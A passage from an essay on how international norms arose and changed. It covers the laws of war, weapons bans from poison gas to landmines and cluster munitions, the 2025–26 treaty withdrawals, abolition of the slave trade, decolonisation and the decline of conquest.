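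Alexander (2015), in *A short history of international humanitarian law*, questions whether a continuous tradition runs from Lieber and Dunant to the present. She shows that the term "international humanitarian law" appeared only in the 1970s, as a product of several groups with different aims. On her account, Protocol I remained vague and contested for years, and lawyers came to treat it as authoritative only at the end of the century. If she is right, the laws of war became humanitarian in the modern sense within about 25 years, and the older codes were partly meant to make war efficient and respectable. Lieber's code fits this description well, but the 1864 convention was plainly meant to help the wounded, so her argument is stronger for the field as a whole than for each of its parts.

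The slow pace of ratification supports her on the timing. By the end of 1982, five years after the conference, only 27 states had ratified Protocol I and 23 had ratified Protocol II. The United States has never ratified Protocol I. The ICRC and sympathetic lawyers increasingly turned to customary law instead, which did not require another conference. In 1994 the UN Security Council gave the tribunal for Rwanda power to try violations committed in an internal conflict, which governments negotiating in the 1970s had thought absurd. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the Duško Tadić case in 1995 that customary law already made such violations war crimes. A 2005 ICRC study listed 161 customary rules and found that about nine in ten applied to civil wars as well as international ones. The American government disputed the study's methods, and most other governments said little.

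Nearly all the laws of war came to apply to civil wars, mainly through court rulings and expert studies. This was one of the largest changes in the field, but during that period states adopted only one treaty revising the Geneva Conventions, a minor one on a new emblem. A researcher who counted treaties would miss the change and record almost thirty years of stability.

### Did armies obey?

James Morrow's 2007 paper *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* is one of the most thorough attempts to measure compliance. Morrow, a political scientist, rated how well each side in the interstate wars of the twentieth century kept the rules on subjects including prisoners, the wounded, bombing and poison gas. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on civilians. Each side's conduct tended to match its enemy's, and more closely when both had ratified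 the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified a treaty behaved better than those that had not, but ratification made little difference to how other governments behaved.

These are correlations, and a government may ratify only what it already intends to do. In *Covenants without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) studied the deliberate killing of civilians in interstate wars and found no evidence that states bound by the treaties did less of it. The two results fit together if the laws of war work mainly through the threat of retaliation. An army that mistreats prisoners puts its own captured soldiers at risk, but it has less to fear from mistreating civilians under its occupation, because those civilians' government may hold nobody it can retaliate against.

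Retaliation also requires the other side to find out about the violation. Witt describes how some Confederate officers killed captured Black soldiers on the spot instead of trying them publicly, apparently because a secret killing was less likely to bring Union reprisals. And writing a rule does not show that its author will keep it. Edwin Glenn, an American officer who led a torture team in the Philippines, later wrote the army manual that forbade what he had done there.

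The law sometimes recorded what armies already did and sometimes went beyond it. Lieber collected customs that many armies already followed, then added new rules on slavery. The 1864 convention revived a practice that had lapsed two generations earlier, though its drafters thought they were inventing it. The 1907 rule on air attack and the 1977 rules on civilians both went beyond what armies did at the time. The 1907 rule failed in the next major war, while the 1977 rules have lasted longer, perhaps because they require less. Some armies now have lawyers check targets in advance, though that practice did not start in 1977, and many belligerents still attack civilians deliberately.

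The four dates for five of these rules show how unusual 1864 was. Several entries are rough, especially in the last two columns.

| Rule | First proposed | Formal rule | Change in conduct | Taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical staff and the wounded are neutral | 1861–62 as a general treaty | 1864 | Gradual, from 1870 | Early twentieth century |
| A common code for armies on land | 1872 | 1899 | Uneven | By 1939, in the view of the Nuremberg judges |
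| No bombardment of undefended towns | 1874 | 1899, and 1907 for air attack | Broke down in both world wars | Never for air attack |
| Minimum standards in civil wars | 1912 | 1949 | Limited | 1990s, among lawyers |
| Distinction, proportionality and precaution in air attack | 1923 | 1977 | Partial, since about 1990 | 1990s, though many fighters reject it |

The first rule took two or three years to get from proposal to treaty, while the other four took between 25 and 54. Those four look sudden if dated only by the treaty, because governments spent just a few weeks at The Hague in 1899 and a few months in Geneva in 1949. Most of the laws of war, though, were prepared over a long time and then formally adopted suddenly, and conduct changed later or not at all. The main exception is the 1864 convention, which succeeded quickly because the armies concerned had almost nothing to lose.

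## How quickly have states banned particular weapons, and do the bans last?

Weapons bans are easier to date than most of the laws of war because each treaty prohibits a specific weapon. Governments have made treaties against poison gas, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No treaty ban binds the states that own nuclear weapons, yet none has used one in war since 1945. The last column of the table is the least certain.

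| Weapon | First proposed | Formal rule | Change in conduct | Taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | By 1899 | 1899 for shells, 1925 for all use in war, 1993 for possession | After 1918, with serious breaches | By the 1990s |
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | 1995 | None needed | Probably, but nothing has tested it |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1992 for a total ban | 1997 | From the mid-1990s | By most members |
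| Cluster munitions | 1974 | 2008 | Since 2008, among members | No |
| Use of nuclear weapons | 1946 | None that binds a nuclear power | No use since 1945 | Disputed |

### Gas and lasers

At The Hague in 1899, a group of governments promised not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. No army had such shells yet. Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that delegates accepted the ban partly because they seemed to be giving up so little. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. German officials said the ban did not apply because the gas came from cylinders rather than shells. Britain retaliated with gas at Loos five months later. By the end of the war, gas had killed roughly 90,000 people and injured more than a million.

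Like the 1907 rule on bombing from the air, the early ban on gas came before the weapon and failed in the next war. But governments tried again in 1925, when the Geneva Protocol prohibited all use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and all could keep stockpiles. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) notes that some states took decades to ratify the protocol. The United States did not do so until 1975. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and Japan used gas in China, but the main European armies did not use it against one another in the Second World War.

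Price thinks fear of retaliation, the obvious explanation, is incomplete, since the same fear did not stop those governments from bombing one another's cities. In his view, the 1899 promise had set gas apart from other weapons, so each later use needed a special decision and excuse. Jeffrey Legro, who compared gas with bombing and submarine warfare in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), puts more weight on what officers were used to. Most armies disliked gas and never built their plans around it, whereas bombing cities was central to how some air forces expected to fight. The two explanations are hard to separate, since armies may have neglected gas partly because they doubted they would ever be allowed to use it.

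In the 1980s Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians, and other governments did little at the time. They later completed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993. It prohibits possession as well as use and provides for inspections, and nearly every state has joined. The full ban came 94 years after the first promise in 1899, and the worst violations occurred early in that period.

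Sweden and Switzerland raised the danger of blinding lasers in 1986, when several armies were working on lasers that could damage eyes at long range. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Armies gave up very little, because they may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people for a short time. The ban has held for three decades, but no one has yet had the kind of strong reason to break it that German commanders thought they had in 1915.

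### How the Ottawa process got round a blocked forum

Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers, but not mines, at the same review conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). CCW members decide by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. Several major armies insisted on keeping mines, which they had used for decades to protect borders and slow infantry, but none insisted on keeping blinding lasers. By the time the conference closed on 3 May 1996, members had tightened the existing rules on mines but had not agreed to the total ban that more than 40 governments wanted.

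They responded with a breakaway treaty, one that willing states negotiate outside a blocked forum. They stayed in the CCW, which still exists. Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to a meeting in Ottawa that October. Maslen and Herby, who later belonged to the ICRC's delegation at the final negotiations, report that the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended his speech on the last day by asking everyone to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. No text had been drafted, and the other governments had not expected the request. Only about 50 governments in the world had publicly endorsed a total ban.

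Austria was able to circulate a draft within weeks because it took much of the material from the CCW talks and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A core group that included Norway, Mexico, South Africa and Switzerland organised support in their own regions. In February 1997 representatives of 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna, and much of the version Austria issued in March remained in the final treaty.

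One of the main disputes was about the word "primarily". The CCW defined anti-personnel mines as those "primarily" designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them, which would have let a government claim that its mines had another main purpose. Austria deleted the word. In a kind of exchange, the new draft left out anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that go off when someone tampers with them.

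Disagreement over verification could have delayed the ban. Some governments wanted inspections like those for chemical weapons, while others thought a humanitarian rule didn't need them. Germany held a meeting on the question in April, but it didn't bring the two sides closer. The ICRC favoured as much verification as possible but urged governments not to delay the ban over it. The treaty relies mostly on members' own reports, with a fact-finding mission if enough members ask for one.

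In June, 97 of the 156 governments at a conference in Brussels signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. Only governments that had endorsed the declaration could vote in the final negotiations, which opened in Oslo on 1 September, and the rest attended as observers. If the delegates could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide. Maslen and Herby also credit the South African chairman, Jakob Selebi, and the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines and died the day before the talks began.

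The United States had announced only in August that it would take full part. It asked for an exception for Korea and another for mines packed together with anti-tank weapons, and the conference refused both. The United States withdrew near the end. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, called this a distraction that didn't change the substance of the text. Delegates adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 121 governments signed it in Ottawa in December, 14 months after Axworthy's speech. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*.

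The voting rule contributed at least as much to this speed as the deadline did, because governments that rejected the aim had no vote and the talks could concentrate on wording. A total prohibition also takes less drafting than a list of exceptions. The campaign had begun before those 14 months, when charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Even so, five years is quick, and hardly anyone was pressing for a total ban in 1987. Of the five weapons, mines come closest to the pattern of long stability followed by sudden change. The ICRC's summary of the treaty, ICRC (*Ottawa explained*), calls it the first complete ban under humanitarian law on a weapon already in widespread use.

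### What the breakaway treaties lost

China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the 35 states outside the mine ban, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that even without these states, 94 countries had finished destroying their stocks by late 2026, more than 55 million mines in all. Mines and other leftover explosives still killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, but half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the ban.

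For a long time, the American refusal to join the mine ban treaty did less harm than campaigners had feared. Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States made no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid for more mine clearance than any other country. Russia's refusal was more serious because members on its border had given up a weapon that their most likely enemy kept, and the treaty offered them nothing in return if Russia attacked.

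Norway used the same method against cluster munitions, which open in the air and scatter bomblets, many of which do not explode until somebody picks them up. Sweden and a few other states had proposed a ban in 1974 without success. In the summer of 2006 Israel scattered up to four million bomblets over southern Lebanon, by UN estimates, and that November the CCW again failed to agree on negotiations. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, where 46 of them promised a treaty by the end of 2008. They adopted the text in Dublin on 30 May 2008, 15 months later.

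They also made concessions that the mine negotiators had refused. Members may fight alongside allies who use cluster munitions, and the ban exempts some weapons that carry fewer than ten large bomblets, each able to find a target and disarm itself. The major military powers stayed out anyway. In 2011 several of them tried to pass a weaker agreement in the CCW, and supporters of the new treaty used the consensus rule to block it. The CCW has kept that rule for its talks on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the CCW agreed on two more years of work but no mandate for a binding treaty.

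### Does the one-third figure hold?

The numbers on either side of Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point for mines, 60 states in May 1997, fit their account well: about 50 governments in October 1996, 97 in June 1997 and 121 in December. (Their article has 124 states ratifying that December. In fact 121 signed and only three of those ratified on the spot.)

But the fit depends on what counts as support. In December 1996, before the Vienna meeting discussed the draft, 157 states voted for a UN resolution urging a binding agreement to ban mines, and none voted against. By that measure, more than four-fifths of the world's states already supported a ban. The deadline may also explain some of the rise, because every government knew it had until the signing ceremony the following December to decide whether to attend.

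Cluster munitions are a harder test. The 46 governments at Oslo in 2007 made up about a quarter of all states, and 107 adopted the text the next year, so the campaign quickly passed a third of states. Growth then slowed, and eighteen years later the convention has 112 parties. Only three states have joined since the start of 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). More than a third of the world's states are also parties to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

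Finnemore and Sikkink said only that norms rarely tip before a third of states adopt them, so neither treaty contradicts them. But both treaties suggest that their other condition, the support of critical states, matters more for whether a norm spreads to nearly every state. A third of the world's governments is enough to write a treaty and make it respectable, but may not be enough to persuade a state that relies on the weapon.

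### Nuclear weapons

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. The commission failed, and no later treaty has barred the nuclear powers from using theirs. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using them would generally break the laws of war, but it could not decide whether this was true for a state whose survival was at stake.

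Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) traces how American leaders came to rule out nuclear use without a treaty banning it. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they had to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons, so they already felt one forming. During the Vietnam War, officials gave nuclear weapons little serious thought, even though the United States was losing to an enemy that had none. Tannenwald concludes that deterrence cannot be the whole explanation. It may explain more than she allows, since China and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and were helping North Vietnam. T. V. Paul calls this restraint a tradition of non-use instead. He argues that leaders hold back because of their reputation and the precedent they would set, and that they might use nuclear weapons if enough were at stake.

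In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how strongly Americans object to using nuclear weapons. They asked people to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and that the United States could destroy the site with either conventional or nuclear missiles. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did. Most respondents apparently objected to using nuclear weapons only when it was unnecessary.

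In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino posed a choice involving many more deaths. Respondents could end a war with Iran either by invading, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or by a nuclear attack on a city, which would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. About 56 per cent preferred the nuclear attack, and nearly half still did when it would kill two million civilians.

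These experiments make it hard to believe that public revulsion would stop a president from using nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence against Tannenwald, who was mainly writing about officials. Unlike survey respondents, officials have to think about allies, retaliation and what other nuclear powers would do next. Still, a norm that only a small group of leaders holds could change when those leaders are replaced, and the record of eighty years of non-use would be little help in predicting that change.

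### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In September 2023 Lithuania joined other members of the cluster munitions convention in condemning "any use of cluster munitions by any actor", according to Just Security's *Lithuania leaving cluster munition treaty*. Ten months later its parliament voted 103 to one to leave. Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions* quotes the defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, as saying that such conventions matter when all countries keep to them, and that Russia did not. The exit took effect on 6 March 2025. No state had denounced a global humanitarian treaty before, according to the ICRC, and at least 47 countries condemned the decision.

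The mine ban lost more members. In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five countries border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine. Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* adds that the United States had recently suggested it might put conditions on its promise to defend NATO allies. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each exit took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, so a border with Russia does not by itself explain why states left.

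The rules on withdrawal probably affected the timing. A member that is at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, but the clause also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave before a war starts. Ukraine was already at war, so withdrawing would not have released it until the war ended. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow, and the other members rejected the suspension that December. Ukraine has since made and used mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped by drones, as The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports.

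The mine ban treaty still had 162 parties in late 2026, because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined while five other states were leaving. Poland planned to buy 14.7 million mines, which would be one of the largest stocks in the world, according to ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026). No state has left the cluster munitions convention since Lithuania did, although Poland considered it. Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since 2008. Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Thailand and Myanmar, all outside the convention, used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

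### Can a norm fall as fast as it rose?

States can abandon a weapons ban faster than they can negotiate a treaty. The 1899 promise not to use gas lasted sixteen years, then broke down in the five months between the battles of Ypres and Loos in 1915. Ten years later governments adopted a broader rule, so the widespread violations had not destroyed the expectation that states should not use gas.

The mine withdrawals took about eleven months from the first joint recommendation to the last exit, a little less than the 14 months of the Ottawa process. But 121 governments signed in 1997, and only five have left. Those five, neighbours with the same enemy, acted almost together, and by November 2026 no government elsewhere had copied them. They may also have left without changing their minds about mines. As in Baumgartner and Jones's account of shifting attention, a parliament may care as much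 about injured farmers as it did before and still vote to leave once the question is how to stop a Russian advance.

What governments say when they break a rule is a better guide to its strength. Syria's government denied using sarin, and Russia denies using chemical weapons in Ukraine. But Russia openly maintains that cluster munitions are lawful, as The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* reports. Poland and Finland also left the mine ban openly, but they presented leaving as a necessity. The remaining members recorded only "regret" in their joint report, and New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that this wording was too weak.

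Rebuilding an arsenal takes longer than leaving a treaty. Finland wants to buy a million mines, roughly as many as it had before it joined the mine ban treaty in 2012, for about €100 million. In October 2026 it had signed no contracts and did not expect the full order until the 2030s, according to European Pravda's *Фінляндія планує угоду щодо закупівлі мільйона протипіхотних мін* (2026). The United States had not joined the treaty, and on 2 December 2025 a single memo from its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the limits on where American forces could use mines. A few months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the investigative group Bellingcat reported signs that American aircraft had dropped mines in Iran, and the White House refused to comment.

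## How did the slave trade, colonial rule and conquest become illegitimate?

Weapons bans seldom made a government give up anything it badly wanted, because states that relied on a weapon mostly stayed out of the treaty banning it. The slave trade, colonial rule and conquest are harder cases because governments profited from all three. In 1780 the major European powers treated them as lawful, but two centuries later hardly any government would defend them in public.

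### The slave trade

What people did about slavery changed suddenly in the 1780s, but most Britons had already thought it was wrong by the middle of the eighteenth century. According to *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999), there was no real constituency for doing anything about it until the early 1780s. This gap between holding a value and acting on it is a central subject of the work of the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*.

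Campaigners in London founded a society against the slave trade in 1787. Two years later, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned for abolition, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Parliament rejected several motions between 1791 and 1805, banned the trade to recently captured colonies in 1806, and banned the rest of the trade in 1807. Twenty years from the society's founding to the final ban was quick, given how much money was at stake. British ships had carried 52 per cent of the people transported as slaves between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar.

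British campaigners expected other countries to follow quickly, but most did not. Traders shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850, only about a third fewer than in the 1790s. Under international law, no navy could stop another country's merchant ships in peacetime without that country's consent, so a slave trader could avoid being stopped just by changing flags.

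The great powers condemned the slave trade at the Congress of Vienna in 1815 but set no date for ending it. Britain then negotiated treaties one country at a time, using bribes and threats. The treaties let British warships search the other country's ships, and courts with judges from both countries decided what to do with captured vessels. France agreed to searches in 1831 but suspended them in 1845 because of public anger at the British navy. The United States did almost nothing to stop slave traders using its flag until 1862. Parliament authorised searches of Portuguese ships in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845 without waiting for consent, so Britain violated freedom of the seas, an existing norm, to enforce the new norm against the slave trade.

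At the peak, around 1850, more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol, according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but traders shipped 2.1 million between 1811 and 1850 alone.

The trade collapsed when the last big buyers stopped importing. Brazil had banned imports in 1831 but barely enforced the ban. In 1850, after British warships attacked slave ships in Brazilian ports, it passed a new law and enforced it. Cuba did the same in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade. *Myths and Lessons of Liberal Intervention* objects that such accounts neglect the Brazilian state's own role and give too much credit to military force. British coercion probably determined when Brazil acted, but years of earlier pressure had achieved little while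 Brazil's government was unwilling to enforce its own law.

Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, stresses that a profitable, centuries-old trade ended within one human lifespan, and she gives much of the credit to the treaties and courts. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) finds a growing international consensus from the mid-1840s that slavery was a crime against humanity. A worldwide treaty came only with the Slavery Convention of 1926, nearly sixty years after the Atlantic trade had ended. It committed its members to suppress the slave trade and to abolish slavery itself as soon as possible.

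### What abolition cost Britain, and why Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Britain also lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. They call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national product in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

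Only 0.05 percentage points of the 1.8 per cent paid for ships, diplomats and courts. Most of the rest is business that Britain gave up, chiefly the slave trade (0.55) and exports to the West Indies (0.54). Higher sugar prices, compensation for slave owners and lost customs revenue account for the remainder. The eight listed items add up to 1.95 per cent, and the extra 0.15 equals the entry for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the slave trade. The total also depends on how much trade Britain would have had if it had kept trading slaves, which nobody can know precisely. But the loss was clearly large. British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after abolition, while competitors who still used slaves more than tripled theirs.

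Kaufmann and Pape do not think belief in human equality is enough to explain Britain's campaign against the slave trade, and they find that foreign activists had almost no influence on it. The core of the movement was Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England. They saw slavery as one of several connected national sins, along with aristocratic rule and a corrupt established church, for which God would punish England. They opposed the slave trade as part of an effort to reform their own country.

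The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807. They won because the main parties were evenly matched and sometimes needed their support, which Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". In 1807 the ruling aristocracy wanted to repair its damaged legitimacy. In 1832 Dissenters helped the Whigs win power and could demand the emancipation of colonial slaves, which Parliament granted the following year. But their influence was limited, and in 1846 Parliament ended the tariff advantage of sugar grown by free workers over sugar grown by slaves.

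This is one case, and Kaufmann and Pape chose it because it was extreme, so it cannot show that moral campaigns generally need a domestic coalition. But it counts against the idea that a great power can start a norm cascade simply by going first. Britain was the leading naval power and the largest slave trader, yet ending its own trade mostly created openings for competitors.

### Would slavery have ended without the campaigners?

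The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that slavery could have lasted much longer, perhaps to the present, if a fairly small group of activists had not campaigned against it. He gives particular credit to eighteenth-century Quakers such as Benjamin Lay. He says that enslaved people had resisted in many societies throughout history, so an explanation of abolition has to show why people who benefited from slavery turned against it in Britain around 1800 and not in earlier slave societies. He uses the case to support his wider argument that values can lock in.

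If slavery was already becoming unprofitable, the campaigners mattered less. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were in decline and that abolition served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape regard this thesis as discredited, because sugar production reached a record in 1805 and Britain's share of it was still rising. Martinez also rejects the view that the trade ended on its own because of industrial capitalism. Their evidence removes one reason to think that abolition was inevitable, but it does not show that nobody else would have taken up the cause.

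In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, Schliesser (2022) complains that MacAskill's account leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slave owners. MacAskill singles out Lay but never mentions Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture and Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the revolution in Haiti. This objection is stronger for slavery than for the slave trade, because slavery ended in Haiti through a revolt that began in 1791, in the United States through a civil war, and in the British colonies with £20 million in compensation for the owners.

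MacAskill would presumably reply that resistance cannot explain abolition, because resistance was common and abolition was rare. But the Haitian revolution, unlike most revolts, destroyed slavery in what had been the richest sugar colony in the world and produced an independent state. A large rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32 also made keeping slavery look more dangerous, less than two years before Parliament voted for emancipation.

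Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, doubts that abolition was so contingent, because in other rights movements many people had similar ideas around the same time. He guesses that particular people shift the timing of such changes only by decades. The dates partly support him, since Denmark decided to end its slave trade in 1792 and the United States banned slave imports in 1808. But these decisions were not fully independent. Danish ministers acted first because they expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then put pressure on smaller countries.

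Progress could also reverse, as it did when France restored slavery in 1802 after abolishing it in 1794. If Kaufmann and Pape are right about the part luck played in British coalitions, abolition could easily have come a generation later. The claim that it might never have come is much larger, and a single history can't settle it.

### Colonial rule

Colonised peoples resisted from the start, but organised demands to end colonial rule everywhere came much later. The Indian National Congress, founded in 1885, did not demand complete independence until 1929. A Pan-African Congress in Paris in 1919 asked only for gradual self-government. In 1927 activists from Asia, Africa and Latin America met in Brussels and founded the League against Imperialism. By then the victors of the First World War had divided Germany's colonies among themselves under League of Nations supervision. The UN Charter of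 1945 mentioned self-determination but set no date for ending colonial rule.

The empires then ended faster than their rulers had planned. India and Pakistan became independent in 1947, and Indonesia won recognition in 1949. As late as January 1959, British officials were thinking of independence for Tanganyika in about 1970 and Kenya in about 1975. Tanganyika became independent in 1961 and Kenya in 1963. Seventeen countries, sixteen of them African, joined the United Nations in 1960, bringing its membership to 99, up from 51 in 1945.

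On 14 December 1960 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, which called for immediate steps to transfer power in all remaining colonies. Eighty-nine states voted for it, none voted against, and nine abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. Colonial governments had long argued that their subjects were not ready to govern themselves. The resolution rejected this defence, declaring that inadequate preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It was not legally binding, but the International Court of Justice has since treated the right to self-determination that it declared as part of customary international law.

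Decolonisation was well under way before the UN General Assembly formally condemned colonial rule in 1960. Much of Asia was already independent, and former colonies supplied many of the votes for the declaration. Each colony that became independent gained a vote and a reason to press for the independence of the rest, so the number of states supporting the norm grew as it took effect. Granovetter's threshold model assumes a group of fixed size, so it would understate how quickly a norm like this can spread.

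Scholars disagree about whether ideas or weakness ended the empires. Philpott thinks ideas of equality and nationalism were decisive, and that colonial nationalists, opponents of empire at home, and the two superpowers used them to pressure European cabinets. Reus-Smit (2013) gives most weight to individual rights. In his account, the system of states grew in five great waves as empires broke up. In the most important waves, including the one after 1945, subject peoples first claimed new rights within an empire and sought states of their own when the empire refused.

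The material explanation is also strong. The Second World War left Britain, France and the Netherlands short of money, and Japan's early victories had destroyed European rule across South-East Asia. France fought expensive wars in Indochina and Algeria and lost both colonies. American officials threatened to cut off Dutch reconstruction aid over Indonesia. Mulder's *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* describes independence as a concession worth making for stability, because the great powers could give up formal control and keep their economic influence.

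But the empires' weakness does not explain why their colonies became independent states instead of passing to stronger powers. When Spain lost a war in 1898, the United States took the Philippines and Puerto Rico. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union could have taken over many European colonies. With a few exceptions, such as the Pacific islands that the United States took from Japan and ran under UN trusteeship, they did not. Each superpower had selfish reasons to favor independence, since it was competing for the new states' friendship, but in earlier centuries the two would probably have competed to take the territory itself.

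Portugal is also a problem for the view that poverty and cost were enough to end empire. It was among the poorest of the colonial powers but held on the longest, fighting three wars in Africa until army officers overthrew its dictatorship in 1974. Opponents of empire had little freedom to organise there, so Portugal fits Philpott's account better. The costs of empire seem to explain much of the timing of each withdrawal, and ideas explain why independence was the only acceptable outcome.

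The new norm entitled colonies to independence, but it usually did not extend to regions of former colonies. Resolution 1514 also condemned attempts to break up existing countries, and in 1964 African governments agreed to keep the borders they had inherited from the empires.

### Conquest before 1928

Revolutionary France renounced wars of conquest in 1790, then conquered much of Europe. Over the next century, governments often did the same, condemning conquest in principle while justifying their own. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) shows that nineteenth-century law was less permissive than people now assume. The right of conquest was a claim to territory already taken, not a general licence to invade. British and American jurists agreed that this right existed, continental European jurists were evenly divided, and South American jurists almost unanimously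 denied it.

Goettlich also finds that between 1815 and 1914 no European state conquered territory from another's formally established colonies. European powers subjugated Africans and Asians with great violence but respected one another's colonial borders, so he calls the arrangement an etiquette of thieves. Conquest continued within Europe because governments could justify it there as national liberation.

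The First World War made opposition to war respectable. The political scientist John Mueller writes that opponents of war went from a derided minority to a clear majority within about five years. The League of Nations Covenant of 1919 committed members to respect one another's territory, and an American campaign to outlaw war began at about the same time. In August 1928 fifteen states signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which renounced war, and 63 eventually joined. The UN Charter made the rule more precise in 1945 by forbidding the threat or use of force against another state's territory or independence.

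### Did the Kellogg–Briand Pact end conquest?

By 1941 most of the pact's members were at war, and historians have mostly treated it as a joke. Lawfare reports that the American diplomat George Kennan called it "childish, just childish". The Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro set out to restore its reputation. With eighteen students, they examined every known case since 1816 of a state taking territory during a military conflict. They summarise the results in *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, published in Gulf News.

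| | 1816–1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of conquest | About one every 10 months | About one every 4 years |
| An average state's yearly risk of being a victim | 1.33% | 0.17% |
| Average area taken per year | 114,088 square miles | 5,772 square miles |

The number of conquests each year fell by almost four-fifths and the area taken fell by 95 per cent, so the average conquest became about three-quarters smaller. The risk to an average state fell by more than the number of conquests, partly because there were more states.

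States still conquered territory between 1929 and 1948, but the victors of the Second World War reversed almost all of these conquests. Hathaway and Shapiro note that the Allies reversed those made since 1928, not just those made after the war began in 1939. For example, Manchuria was returned to China, and Ethiopia was freed from Italy. The Soviet Union was the main exception, because Stalin insisted on keeping land it had taken.

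These reversals are weaker evidence than they seem. History News Network objects that the conquerors gave the land back only because the Second World War forced them to. Nearly all the reversed conquests had been made by the losing side, while the Soviet Union, which won, kept its gains. The Allies also applied the 1928 cut-off inconsistently, since they took Taiwan and Korea from Japan, which had acquired them in 1895 and 1910.

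Mulder's more serious objection is that Hathaway and Shapiro treat 1816 to 1928 as a single period, which hides a decline in conquest that began before the pact. Imperial powers took nearly 9 million square kilometres in the 1880s and more than 7 million in the 1890s, but the figure then fell steeply. From March 1921 to April 1928 he finds only two seizures by force worldwide, the United States' annexation of a Pacific reef and Lithuania's occupation of a district on the Baltic coast. At Hathaway and Shapiro's average rate, there would have been about eight.

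Brazeal adds in *Law, War, and Four Modes of Conflict* that in 1907 governments had already restricted wars to collect debts, a change that Hathaway and Shapiro also credit to the pact. Mulder thinks the great powers outlawed war because they were satisfied with their conquests and a ban would hold back new competitors. This motive makes the pact less noble but may help explain why they signed it.

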